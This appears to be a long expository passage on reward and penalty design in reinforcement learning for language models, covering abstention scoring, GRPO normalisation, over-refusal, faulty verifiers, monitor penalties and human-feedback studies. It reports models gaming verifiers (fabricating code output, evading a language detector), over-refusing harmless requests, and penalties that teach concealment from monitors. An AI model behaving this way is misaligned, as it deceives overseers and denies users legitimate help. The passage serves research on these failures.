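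### Training with three scores

Developers can also put the penalty into the training reward. In *TruthRL*, a study from Meta and the University of Virginia, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Correct answers scored +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. For comparison, they ran the same training with abstentions also scored −1. The table gives percentages for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which could consult retrieved documents.

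| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Two scores | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three scores | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

Training with two scores produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention. Adding a third score halved the errors but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, which is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 18% of the benefit of a right one. On hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with three scores abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with two got nearly all of them wrong.

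Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for abstaining on questions that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This lowered the difference between right and wrong answers from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They suggest that the list of unknown questions went out of date as the model learned.

A further test changed the score for abstaining to −0.5 or +0.5 and kept the scores for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1. GRPO rescales the scores in each group, so only their relative spacing matters. Scores of +1, +0.5 and −1 train the model exactly as +1, 0 and −3 would, so the test is equivalent to varying $L$.

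| Score for abstaining | Equivalent $L$ | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at $L=1$ | Score at $L=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 3 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a score of 0 for abstaining is best and that rewarding abstention makes the model too cautious. But they measure success at $L=1$, the same penalty that a score of 0 implies. For a user who considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a right answer is good, the third model is the best of the three and the only one that does better than always abstaining.

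The model also began abstaining on roughly the right questions. Between the second and third rows, abstentions rise by 9.7 points and right answers fall by 6.1, so the model had been right on about 63% of the questions it newly declined. That accuracy is above the threshold for answering at $L=1$ and below the threshold at $L=3$.

### The penalty inside a GRPO group

The size of the penalty cancels out of GRPO's advantages when a group contains only two different scores, but it can matter when there is a third. Suppose four responses to a question consist of one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. With a penalty of $L=1$, the average score is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. The table gives the resulting advantages for this and other penalties.

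| $L$ | Right answer | Abstention | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 3 | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |
| 9 | +1.10 | +0.89 | −1.00 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 mainly strengthens the push towards abstaining and weakens the push towards the right answer. It hardly changes the push against wrong answers. As $L$ grows without limit, the right answer and the abstention both approach +1, so in the limit the update reinforces them equally.

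Abstaining scores 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's average score is negative. With $n_c$ right and $n_w$ wrong answers, this happens when $Ln_w>n_c$. Equivalently, the share of attempts that succeed must be below $L/(1+L)$, which is the threshold rule applied to the group's success rate. In a group with two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, two thirds of the attempts succeed, so abstaining has a negative advantage at $L=1$ and a positive one at $L=3$.

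This breaks down when the model rarely attempts an answer. A group of 16 with 15 abstentions and one attempt contains only two different scores, so the attempt has an advantage of +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Che and colleagues show that training then favours answering, on average, whenever $p$ is above 0.5. A penalty of 9 is supposed to make the model abstain on a question it gets right 70% of the time, but training pushes it towards answering.

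Once attempts are common, the larger penalty starts to discourage answering. For questions between the two thresholds, Che and colleagues find that the answer rate settles on the order of one attempt per group. The group size, rather than $L$, then determines how often the model answers. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the intended threshold, because a lone wrong answer then discourages answering $L$ times as strongly as a lone right answer encourages it.

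### When a model stops answering

When a model can't yet answer a question, many groups of its responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and training reinforces abstaining in all of these groups. *KARL* (2026) reports that such groups dominate what the model learns about abstention early in training, and calls the result the "abstention trap". The model gives up on questions it might have learned to answer, and once every response in a group is an abstention, learning on that question stops.

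Che and colleagues identify a related failure that doesn't depend on GRPO's standard deviation. Write the probability that the model answers as $a=\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $v$ a logit that starts at $v_0$. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ towards the original model, the gradient of the objective with respect to $v$ is

$$a(1-a)\left[\,p-(1-p)L-\beta(v-v_0)\right]$$

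The first term in the brackets is the expected score for answering, and the last is the KL penalty's pull back towards the original model. Both are multiplied by $a(1-a)$. At an answer rate of 1 in 1,000, this factor is 0.4% of its value at one half, so the reward and the KL penalty both have little effect. In its usual direction, KL divergence also stays low when a model loses a behaviour, such as answering. If the original model answered 88% of questions, a model that never answers has a divergence of only 2.1 nats. A KL penalty in the opposite direction would keep the answer rate above a minimum.

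A model that could adjust $v$ separately for every question would still learn the threshold rule, at least with a weak KL penalty. Sharing parameters across questions can prevent this. In one of Che and colleagues' simulations, the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, with a penalty of 4.5. Answering scores an average of +0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one, or −1.475 overall. The best policy answers only the easy half, but the hard questions have a stronger effect on the shared parameters and move them towards abstaining in general. The simulated model ended up answering nothing, even with a good internal signal of which questions it was likely to get right. Its average reward rose steadily towards zero, which would look like progress on a training chart.

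The same thing happened when the researchers tested a real model. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10, kept abstaining for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the held-out easy questions.

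These tests made collapse easy to produce. The model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, and the researchers mixed the questions so that answering all of them would lose points. Che and colleagues suggest that *TruthRL* escaped collapse because its penalty was only 1 and its data may have been easier, especially with retrieved documents. That may not be the whole explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in *TruthRL* also started with a clearly negative score on the CRAG test when it had no documents, getting 30.6% of questions right and 48.1% wrong. After training, it got 24.9% right and 8.7% wrong, so it still answered about a third of the questions.

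Training without penalties can also make a model too cautious. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, which uses no penalties and trains a model to imitate the response "I don't know" on questions it had failed. The original model solved 83.0% of the math problems in GSM8K, which were not in the training data. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%. The model trained with three scores abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

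### Changing the score or removing the choice

Several groups adjust the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. *TIAR* (2026) argues that scoring correct answers +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1 fixes the threshold for answering at 0.5 for every question. Its own reward for abstaining runs from +1 when all attempts at a question fail, through 0 when half succeed, to −1 when all succeed. The threshold is still 0.5, however, because abstaining has the higher expected score only when fewer than half of the attempts succeed. The new reward instead widens the gap between the expected scores for answering and abstaining on very easy and very hard questions.

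*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that search for information before answering. It estimates how often an earlier version of the model, trained without the option to abstain, gets each question right, and bases the reward for abstaining on that estimate. During training it subtracts a penalty, recalculated for each batch, to correct the model if its behaviour collapses.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes another approach, UCPO, which filters groups by setting all their advantages to zero unless they contain both a right and a wrong answer. This prevents the abstention trap, since groups of only wrong answers and abstentions no longer count. But those groups also show which questions the model can't answer. UCPO doesn't directly train the model to abstain on questions it never gets right, so the model has to generalise from questions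 it sometimes gets right.

Che and colleagues would remove abstention from training altogether. Their model answers every question and also reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. With $Y=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its score is

$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2$$

The squared term is smallest on average when $c$ equals the true chance that the answer is right. The user, or the software around the model, then discards answers whose confidence is below the threshold for the current penalty. The penalty can change without retraining the model.

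The first term keeps a model from scoring higher by answering wrongly on purpose. With $\alpha=0$, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence scores 0.76 on average, while one that deliberately answers wrongly with a confidence of 0 scores 1. With $\alpha=2$, the first model scores 1.56 and the second still scores 1. Any $\alpha$ above 1 rewards accuracy over deliberate error on every question.

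In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\alpha=2$, the share of questions answered after applying the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers used a small added component to read the model's confidence from its internal state. The study did not test whether a model could report its confidence as reliably in words, and both models it used belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

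### Refusing harmful requests

The threshold rule also applies to requests that might be harmful. Let helping with a harmless request score +1, refusing score 0, and helping with a harmful request score $-L$, and let $p$ be the probability that the request is harmless. Suppose 5% of the people who ask a certain question about poisons intend harm and the model can't tell them from the rest, so $p=0.95$. With $L=9$ the threshold is 0.9, and the model should answer. With $L=99$ the threshold is 0.99, and the model should refuse everyone, turning away 19 harmless people for each one who intends harm. Developers call refusing harmless requests over-refusal.

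One correction is to penalise refusals of harmless requests too. If each such refusal scores $-c$, the threshold for answering becomes $L/(1+L+c)$. With $L=99$ and $c=10$, the threshold falls to 0.9, and the model should once again answer the question about poisons.

GRPO can remove the effect of the penalty's size. During training, each request is labelled harmless or harmful, so helping always scores +1 on a harmless request and $-L$ on a harmful one. Each group contains responses to a single request, so it has at most two different scores, and $L$ cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. At any given rate of refusal, helpful responses then gain as much on a harmless request as they lose on a harmful one. If the two kinds of request look alike to the model, training favours helping whenever more than half are harmless, even with $L=99$. To make training reflect the penalty,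 the developer has to leave out the division by the standard deviation, reweight the advantages afterwards or change the proportion of harmful requests in the data.

Choosing $L$ in advance is also difficult, because few developers can say how many good answers would make up for one harmful one. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, adjusts the weight on harm during training. It uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and the developer sets a limit on average harm. The weight rises while the average is above the limit and falls while it is below. Since the limit applies to an average, very safe responses to some requests can offset harmful responses to others.

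OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, changes the model's options instead of the penalty's weight. It penalises unsafe content, more heavily for more serious harm, and rewards safe responses for being helpful. A model can then earn a reward by giving safe general information or by refusing and suggesting an alternative. In the poison example with $L=99$, a full answer has an expected score of −4 and a bare refusal scores 0. If general advice on safe storage is harmless whoever receives it and scores 0.5, it is the best response, and the model doesn't have to guess who is asking.

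### Stacked penalties in a small model

A model can find a safe response that its designers did not intend. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles. A post typically received a reward between 0.1 and 0.8, depending on its similarity to posts that had done well. There were separate penalties for copying the prompt, lack of variety, repetition, certain text patterns and empty responses, which together could reach 0.85. The model began to repeat its prompt, and later the standing instructions given before every task.

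Krishnan and Evans conclude that the model defaulted to familiar text because any creative post risked several penalties at once, much as other models default to "I don't know". They cut the penalties by 60–75% and recommend that the total penalty never exceed half of a typical reward.

Their evidence for this rule is thin. They give 0.85 as the penalty total that caused the trouble, but also as the total after they cut it from 2.8. That figure is also above the recommended limit. They also blame the standing instructions, which the model had seen in the same words throughout training, and rewrote them too. Without a run that changed only the penalties, it is unclear whether the penalties or the instructions caused the echoing.

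## Rewards and penalties given in error

A penalty for wrong answers teaches accuracy only if it falls on wrong answers. Verifiers make two kinds of mistake: they reward a fraction $f$ of wrong responses and penalise a fraction $m$ of right ones. (Most papers call these false positives and false negatives.)

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier measurements of both kinds of error. In one mathematics dataset, over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Language models used as judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that began with a particular stock phrase.

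### Random errors

Suppose that a right response should score 1 and a wrong one 0, and that the verifier errs at random, whatever the response looks like. A right response then scores $1-m$ on average and a wrong one $f$. With $R$ for the correct score,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}\mid R]=f+(1-f-m)\,R$$

so errors shrink the average gap between right and wrong by the factor $1-f-m$.

In their main simulations, Cai and colleagues set $f$ to 0.1 and $m$ to 0.2. A right response then scores 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The gap is 0.7 instead of 1, so the average policy-gradient update keeps its direction but is 70% as large. This holds even when most rewards are false. On a question that the model gets right 5% of the time, 4% of all responses are right and rewarded, while 9.5% are wrong and rewarded. Training still favours right responses on average, because a right response is eight times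 as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward.

The direction reverses if $f+m$ exceeds 1. With $f=0.6$ and $m=0.5$, a wrong response scores more on average than a right one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO training as a choice among fixed responses and finds the same boundary. Wrong responses die out when the sum is below 1, and reward errors mainly slow learning, but wrong responses take over when the sum is above 1.

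Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The first replaces each score $s$ with $(s-f)/(1-f-m)$. In the example, a 1 becomes 1.29 and a 0 becomes −0.14, which restores averages of 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones. The second requires only $m$ and gives accepted responses a weight of $m$ and rejected ones $m-1$, here +0.2 and −0.8. Right responses then have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −0.7, so on average the training only penalizes.

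Both corrections rescale the rewards and shift the baseline, so neither changes the direction of the average update. GRPO would cancel them when it normalises the scores in each group, so Cai and colleagues omit this step. In a test with a real rule-based checker, they estimated $m$ by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. The second correction raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks from 41.1% to 43.1%. Dropping the normalisation may have contributed to this gain.

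Byun and Perrault (2025), in *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks*, offer a remedy that doesn't require the error rates. They borrow it from image classification, where the usual loss reacts most strongly to labels that the classifier considered improbable, which may simply be wrong. Their symmetric loss adds a second term. For a rewarded action with probability $\pi$ and advantage $A$, the basic policy gradient's push on the logit changes from $A(1-\pi)$ to

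$$A(1-\pi)(\alpha+\beta\pi)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights of the two terms. With both at 1, the second term makes the push 50% stronger for an action with a probability of 0.5 but only 1% stronger for one with a probability of 0.01. Feedback on improbable actions therefore counts for relatively less.

In a 2024 version of the paper, Byun and Perrault tested the symmetric loss on 22 Atari video games and randomly switched 10% of the rewards between 0 and 1. PPO with the symmetric loss beat ordinary PPO in 19 games, compared with 16 when the rewards were accurate. It scored 1,011 to ordinary PPO's 704 in Ms. Pac-Man, but only 23 to 509 in Frostbite. They also trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model that scored some empty summaries above real ones. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 52.5% of the time when the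 model was trained with the symmetric loss, and 43.3% of the time when it was trained with ordinary PPO.

It is less clear that the loss works by making training robust to errors. It brought only marginal gains with a simpler algorithm, A2C. The PPO version divides the second term by the action's old probability. For a rewarded action, this gives the second term the same gradient as PPO's own term before clipping, but the formula doesn't clip the second term. The gains may therefore come from larger and less restricted updates.

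The Atari test also changed the task. With $f=m=0.1$, the average reward is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the true reward, so the agent gets a small bonus for each step it stays alive. This may be why ordinary PPO scored higher with the faulty rewards in two of the eight games in the paper's main table.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Real verifiers often make the same mistake on the same kind of response, and a model can learn the pattern. If a verifier always accepts a certain wrong response, training reinforces that response each time the model samples it. The model then produces it more often and receives more false rewards.

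If the verifier always rejects a particular correct response, each penalty makes that response rarer, until the model stops producing it. After that, there are no more false penalties, but also no new data that could reveal the mistake. This does little harm if the model can give another correct response that the verifier accepts. But if the verifier rejects every correct answer in a subject, the model can't learn that subject.

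Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of pattern in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They used sums of decimal numbers so that they could compare a deliberately faulty verifier with an exact one. Their two models answered about 20% of the sums correctly at the start and about 90% after training with the exact verifier.

The harshest false penalty in the study rejected every correct answer written in English. Almost no correct answer earned a reward at first, but this only delayed learning. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

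False rewards did more lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain margin of the right one, nearly all wrong answers were earning rewards by about step 50. By then, all the answers in most groups received the same score, so learning stalled before the models reached the accuracy they achieved with the exact verifier.

In another test, the verifier accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model wrote code that it could not run and made up the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the average advantage that responses with the rewarded pattern, here a word, would have under an exact verifier. If a pattern is common at the start of training, rewarding it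 tends to make accuracy collapse when this average is negative and plateau when it is positive.

The initial error rate predicted the final results poorly. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer gave fewer false rewards at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse final results. Using the exact verifier on every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

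Evidence from real verifiers is mixed. When Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a small language model as the only judge, it scored 29.6%, compared with 41.1% with a rule-based checker. The checker mainly errs by penalising correct answers, while such judges tend to reward wrong ones, but the two may also differ in how often they err. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used real test suites that were too lenient but still favoured correct programs on average. Training did not make false rewards more common overall, but nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated in certain tasks.

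### Errors that do no harm, or help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, define a reward error as any difference between the reward used in training and the true reward. They classify errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises.

| Type | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad response scores higher than the best one | Training can settle on the bad response |
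| Harmful | A bad response that is likelier than the best one gets a middling score | Training can stall at the bad response |
| Harmless | A response other than the best gets a wrong score below the model's initial average | The response generally does not gain probability |
| Harmless | A very unlikely response gets a wrong score | It hardly affects the updates |
| Helpful | A mediocre response that is likelier than the best one gets a low score | Training can reach the best response sooner |

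A false penalty can help a policy learn the best response. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 2%, and a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%. Each of the other 68 responses has a reward of −1 and a probability of 1%. One exact policy-gradient step of size 1 on the true rewards raises the mediocre response's probability to 38% and lowers the best one's to 1.8%. If the verifier wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the same step raises the best response's probability to 2.1%.

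Shang and colleagues prove that training on the true reward can take arbitrarily longer than training with the false penalty if the best response is rare enough at the start. Their theorem covers one best response, one mediocre response and any number of bad ones, which share nothing that would make learning about one affect another. As in Huang and colleagues' slow case, the more common response crowds out the best one.

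If the best response has initial probability $\pi$, the proof gives a time of at least order $\pi^{-14/13}$ on the true reward and at most order $\pi^{-1}$ on the reward with the error. Constants aside, these bounds differ by a factor of only 2.9 when $\pi$ is one in a million, so the theorem guarantees a long delay but not a large relative speed-up from the error.

The guarantee that errors on unlikely responses are harmless is also limited, because the initial probability it requires shrinks exponentially with the length of training. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, some initially rare patterns did spread. Real responses also share features, so a mediocre response that resembles the best one may not be an obstacle, and penalising it could hold back the best one too.

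Shang and colleagues tested partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One scheme gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter scheme let it learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes usually worked. In some further runs, the model learned both constraints with partial credit and failed without it, so the difference in initial difficulty alone does not determine which scheme works better.

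They also used the classification to evaluate reward models. The usual test counts every pair of responses that the reward model ranks wrongly. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the language model's average, because training is unlikely to reinforce that response. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the language models' improvement better than the old one, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

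### What the scores cannot reveal

The verifier's scores, which a developer sees during training, can rise while the model gets worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, September 2026) analyses this case under the assumption that the verifier accepts every right response ($m=0$) but also accepts some wrong ones.

Suppose a model has one right response and two wrong ones, and the verifier accepts one of the wrong responses and rejects the other. The table shows exact policy-gradient steps of size 1.

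| Step | Right | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 13% | 56% | 31% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 9% | 83% | 8% | 0.92 |

Both accepted responses score 1, but the one that starts out more common gains faster. At first the right response gains as well, at the expense of the rejected one. Later it loses more to the accepted error than it gains. With $p$ for the share of responses accepted, $q$ for the share of those that are wrong, and dots for rates of change, Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls exactly when

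$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

In a neural network, a wrong response that is rewarded by mistake can also become more common while it is still rare, if the training updates that favour right responses over rejected ones favour the wrong response even more.

More data from the same verifier can't show which of its accepted responses are wrong. If all the right ones were wrong and all the wrong ones were right, every prompt, response, score and update in the training record would stay the same. A monitor that has only this record can't distinguish the two cases, and a change that reduces errors in one case reduces right responses in the other. Knowledge of the task from outside the record can show which case is true.

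A KL penalty towards a reference policy doesn't supply this knowledge, because it restricts how far the model moves but not in which direction. If training uses exact gradients and starts from the reference policy, the KL divergence never exceeds the gain in average reward divided by $\beta$. The probability of accepted errors can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. If the average reward starts at 0.5 and $\beta$ is 10, that is at most 16 percentage points. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the bound is above 100 points, so it sets no limit. If a model already makes fewer errors than the reference policy, the penalty pulls it back towards making more.

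To fix this, Moya and colleagues check whether some of the accepted responses are correct and train the model against the errors they find. They remove any part of this training update that would change how fast the average reward grows. Since every accepted response is either right or wrong, any probability the update takes from accepted errors then goes to correct responses.

One experiment tested audits of accepted responses on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was correct in those two digits and wrong before them. After GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but 2.2% were right. Auditing every accepted response raised the share of right responses to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The researchers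 had designed the task to encourage such errors, and had already trained the model on examples that included wrong responses the verifier accepted. Audits that contain errors would be less effective.

### Penalties that depend on detection

Monitors for misconduct also miss cases. Suppose breaking a rule raises a model's reward by $G$, and a monitor detects this with probability $d$ and subtracts a penalty $P$. The average gain is $G-dP$, so breaking the rule pays whenever

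$$G>dP$$

With $G=1$, the penalty has to exceed 10 to deter the model if the detection rate is 10%, and 100 if the rate is 1%.

False alarms weaken the deterrent further. If the monitor also penalises a fraction $e$ of honest responses, breaking the rule pays when $G>(d-e)P$. With $d=0.1$ and $e=0.02$, the penalty must exceed $12.5G$ to deter rule-breaking, and at that level an honest response loses $0.25G$ on average.

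Under GRPO, even a very large penalty may not deter a model from breaking a rule. Suppose half of a group of 16 responses break the rule and score 1, the rest follow it and score 0, and the monitor detects 1% of violations. In 92% of such groups it catches none, and the eight violations have advantages of +1 each, or +8 in total. In nearly all the other groups it catches one. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that response's advantage cannot fall below −3.87, however large the penalty, and the seven undetected violations still have advantages of at least about +0.26 each. The eight violations in such a group therefore total no less than about −2.1, so training favours breaking the rule on average. Without the division, a penalty above 100 would deter the model, as the formula implies.

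Penalties that apply only when a monitor detects misconduct can also teach a model to conceal it.

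## How people give praise and punishment to learning machines

A person who scolds a robot after a correct move may be objecting to what it is about to do next, whereas a verifier that penalises a correct answer has made a mistake. Early systems for training machines with praise and punishment ignored this difference by treating human feedback as a reward function, a fixed rule that assigns a number to each state and action. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* by watching people train a simulated robot.

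### Teaching a robot to bake

The computer game Sophie's Kitchen has a robot called Sophie, a shelf, a table and an oven. To bake a cake, Sophie must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Sophie learns by Q-learning. The trainer can't choose actions for the robot but can send it a number between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse down or up. Of 18 people who played, 17 taught Sophie the task.

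On average, 69.8% of a trainer's feedback was positive. Most trainers praised more than they punished even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so the robot's progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, and several trainers said they thought it would learn better from praise. Trainers may also have stopped punishing because punishment had no visible effect.

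Trainers could also click on an object to show what their feedback was about. The instructions described these messages as feedback, but for eight trainers, fewer than half of the messages concerned the last object Sophie had used. Fifteen of the 18 trainers praised the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. No step of the recipe produces that situation, so the praise must have meant "use this next". The algorithm ignored which object was clicked and credited the praise to Sophie's last action. If Sophie had just put down the eggs, praising the empty bowl reinforced putting down the eggs.

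The number of feedback messages per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire of giving them. Sophie's learning was visible mainly when it started again after a failure, and trainers said they gave more feedback once they realised it was working. Feedback at the start would have helped Q-learning more.

One remedy is to give people a separate way to say what they want the machine to do next. In a companion paper also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) added such guidance to the game and found significant improvements on several measures of learning. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) reports further experiments in which the robot, Sophie, looked at objects before choosing an action. Trainers then gave less guidance when Sophie had few options and more when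 it had many.

### Punishment as a request to undo

In ordinary Q-learning, a punishment only changes an estimate. Sophie's learning rate was 0.3, so if all estimates start at 0, a punishment of −1 lowers the estimate for the last action to −0.3. By then Sophie is in a new state, and the lower estimate doesn't affect its choices until it returns to the previous state. To the trainer, the robot seems to have ignored the punishment.

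Thomaz and colleagues proposed that negative feedback should also make the robot, Sophie, reverse its last action if possible, for example by putting down an object it has just picked up. This returns Sophie to the state where it made the mistake. Because the feedback has lowered its estimate of that action's value, Sophie is immediately more likely to choose a different one. Praise does not trigger a reversal. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that negative feedback concerns both the past action and what the robot should do now.

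Thomaz concludes from experiments with the game and a physical robot, Leonardo, that treating praise and punishment differently can make learning more efficient and robust. When a robot undoes an action after punishment, the trainer sees it respond and the robot can try again immediately. Either effect could explain an improvement. Testing a robot that only acknowledged the punishment, perhaps by shaking its head, would help to separate the two effects.

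Some mistakes cannot be undone. If Sophie put the eggs in the oven, for example, the attempt ended at once. People often try to prevent such mistakes by punishing an action before it happens, as when an owner shouts at a dog that is about to run into the road. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* adapts a learning system called TAMER to use this kind of feedback. A robot can then learn to avoid a catastrophe without first causing one, as long as the trainer can tell what it is about to do.

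### An incentive or a message

A dog owner who gives their dog a biscuit may expect the dog to want more biscuits, or to understand that it did the right thing. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) and *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) turn these expectations into two models of the learner that a teacher might have in mind.

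A reward-maximising learner adds up present and future feedback, with later feedback discounted, and chooses the actions with the highest total. An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about the behaviour $\pi^*$ that the teacher wants. After a history $h$ of states $s_i$, actions $a_i$ and feedback $f_i$, it calculates

$$P(\pi^*\mid h)\ \propto\ P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

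and takes the action that is most probably correct. Praise makes every target behaviour that includes the praised action more likely, and punishment makes it less likely.

Both learners respond to feedback in the same way if the task is to press one of several levers once. To tell them apart, Ho and colleagues used a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid. The dog starts at the bottom left and has to follow a path two tiles up and then two tiles right to a house, staying out of the garden that covers the other four tiles. The teacher watches each move and responds on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to treats (1).

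Suppose a teacher praises a dog for each correct step and for leaving the garden, scolds it for entering the garden, and gives it treats for entering the house. Walking straight to the house earns 2.5. From the tile just before the house, the dog can also step down into the garden, left onto the path, then up and right, back to the same tile. This loop earns one scolding and three praises, a gain of 1. A reward-maximising dog with ten steps a day should go round once before entering the house, and one with unlimited time and no discount should never go in. Even if a shock replaces the scolding, the loop earns 0.5. Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle circled for the same reason. An action-signalling learner avoids the loop because each praise or scolding correctly labels one step.

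In the first experiment, 39 people responded to all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog. A six-step tour up the path and back through the garden earned an average of +1.20. The participants also said which sequences of feedback they thought a dog would like, and 35 of the 39 thought it would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing. Based on these answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that they would expect a dog to find worthwhile.

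Mixing shocks and "Good dog!" on one scale might have confused people, because a shock sounds like an incentive and praise sounds like a message. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with separate scales for physical and verbal responses. With the physical scale, 36 of 40 people created loops, and with the verbal scale, 35 of 40 did.

About two fifths of the original participants labelled individual actions as right or wrong. Another two fifths responded to the type of tile, praising the dog for stepping onto the path even when it was walking away from the house. A dog that maximises reward can collect praise under that scheme by pacing back and forth.

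### Teachers who keep praising

A teacher might praise each step at first and stop once the dog has learned, which would remove the loops. Ho and colleagues tested this by having people train a single dog that was programmed to improve regardless of their feedback. People did reduce their rewards as the dog improved, but slowly. After two days of perfect performance, the dog made the six-step tour, and the 37 teachers still gave it +0.67 on average. With 41 new teachers and seven perfect days, the average fell to +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Praise for the correct steps along the path also declined but still averaged 0.43.

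In the last three studies, the dogs actually learned. Each study had 180 participants, divided among four reward-maximising algorithms and two action-signalling ones. All six algorithms learned to stay on the path, but people often failed to get the reward-maximising ones into the house. The task was not too hard, because simulated teachers could train all six algorithms by giving a large reward only at the house and punishing steps into the garden or backwards. A version with a virtual child instead of a dog gave similar results.

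The human teachers did not lower their praise for the algorithms that exploited it. In the first of these studies, they gave slightly more praise to algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at finding loops. Ho and colleagues conclude that people are strongly biased towards using rewards and punishments as communication.

The results are clear evidence against the idea that people design effective incentives, but weaker evidence about what people intend. A teacher who means to give incentives but fails to foresee the loop gives the same feedback as one who means to communicate. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly make this mistake. The teachers may also have failed to adapt because they held a firm belief about the learner, or because they had trouble working out why the dog was walking in circles. The distinction matters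 less to someone designing a learner, because the feedback contains loops either way.

### Learning rules that fit the feedback

The simplest protection is to make the learner short-sighted. TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed, learns to predict the human feedback $\hat H(s,a)$ for each action and then chooses

$$a=\arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

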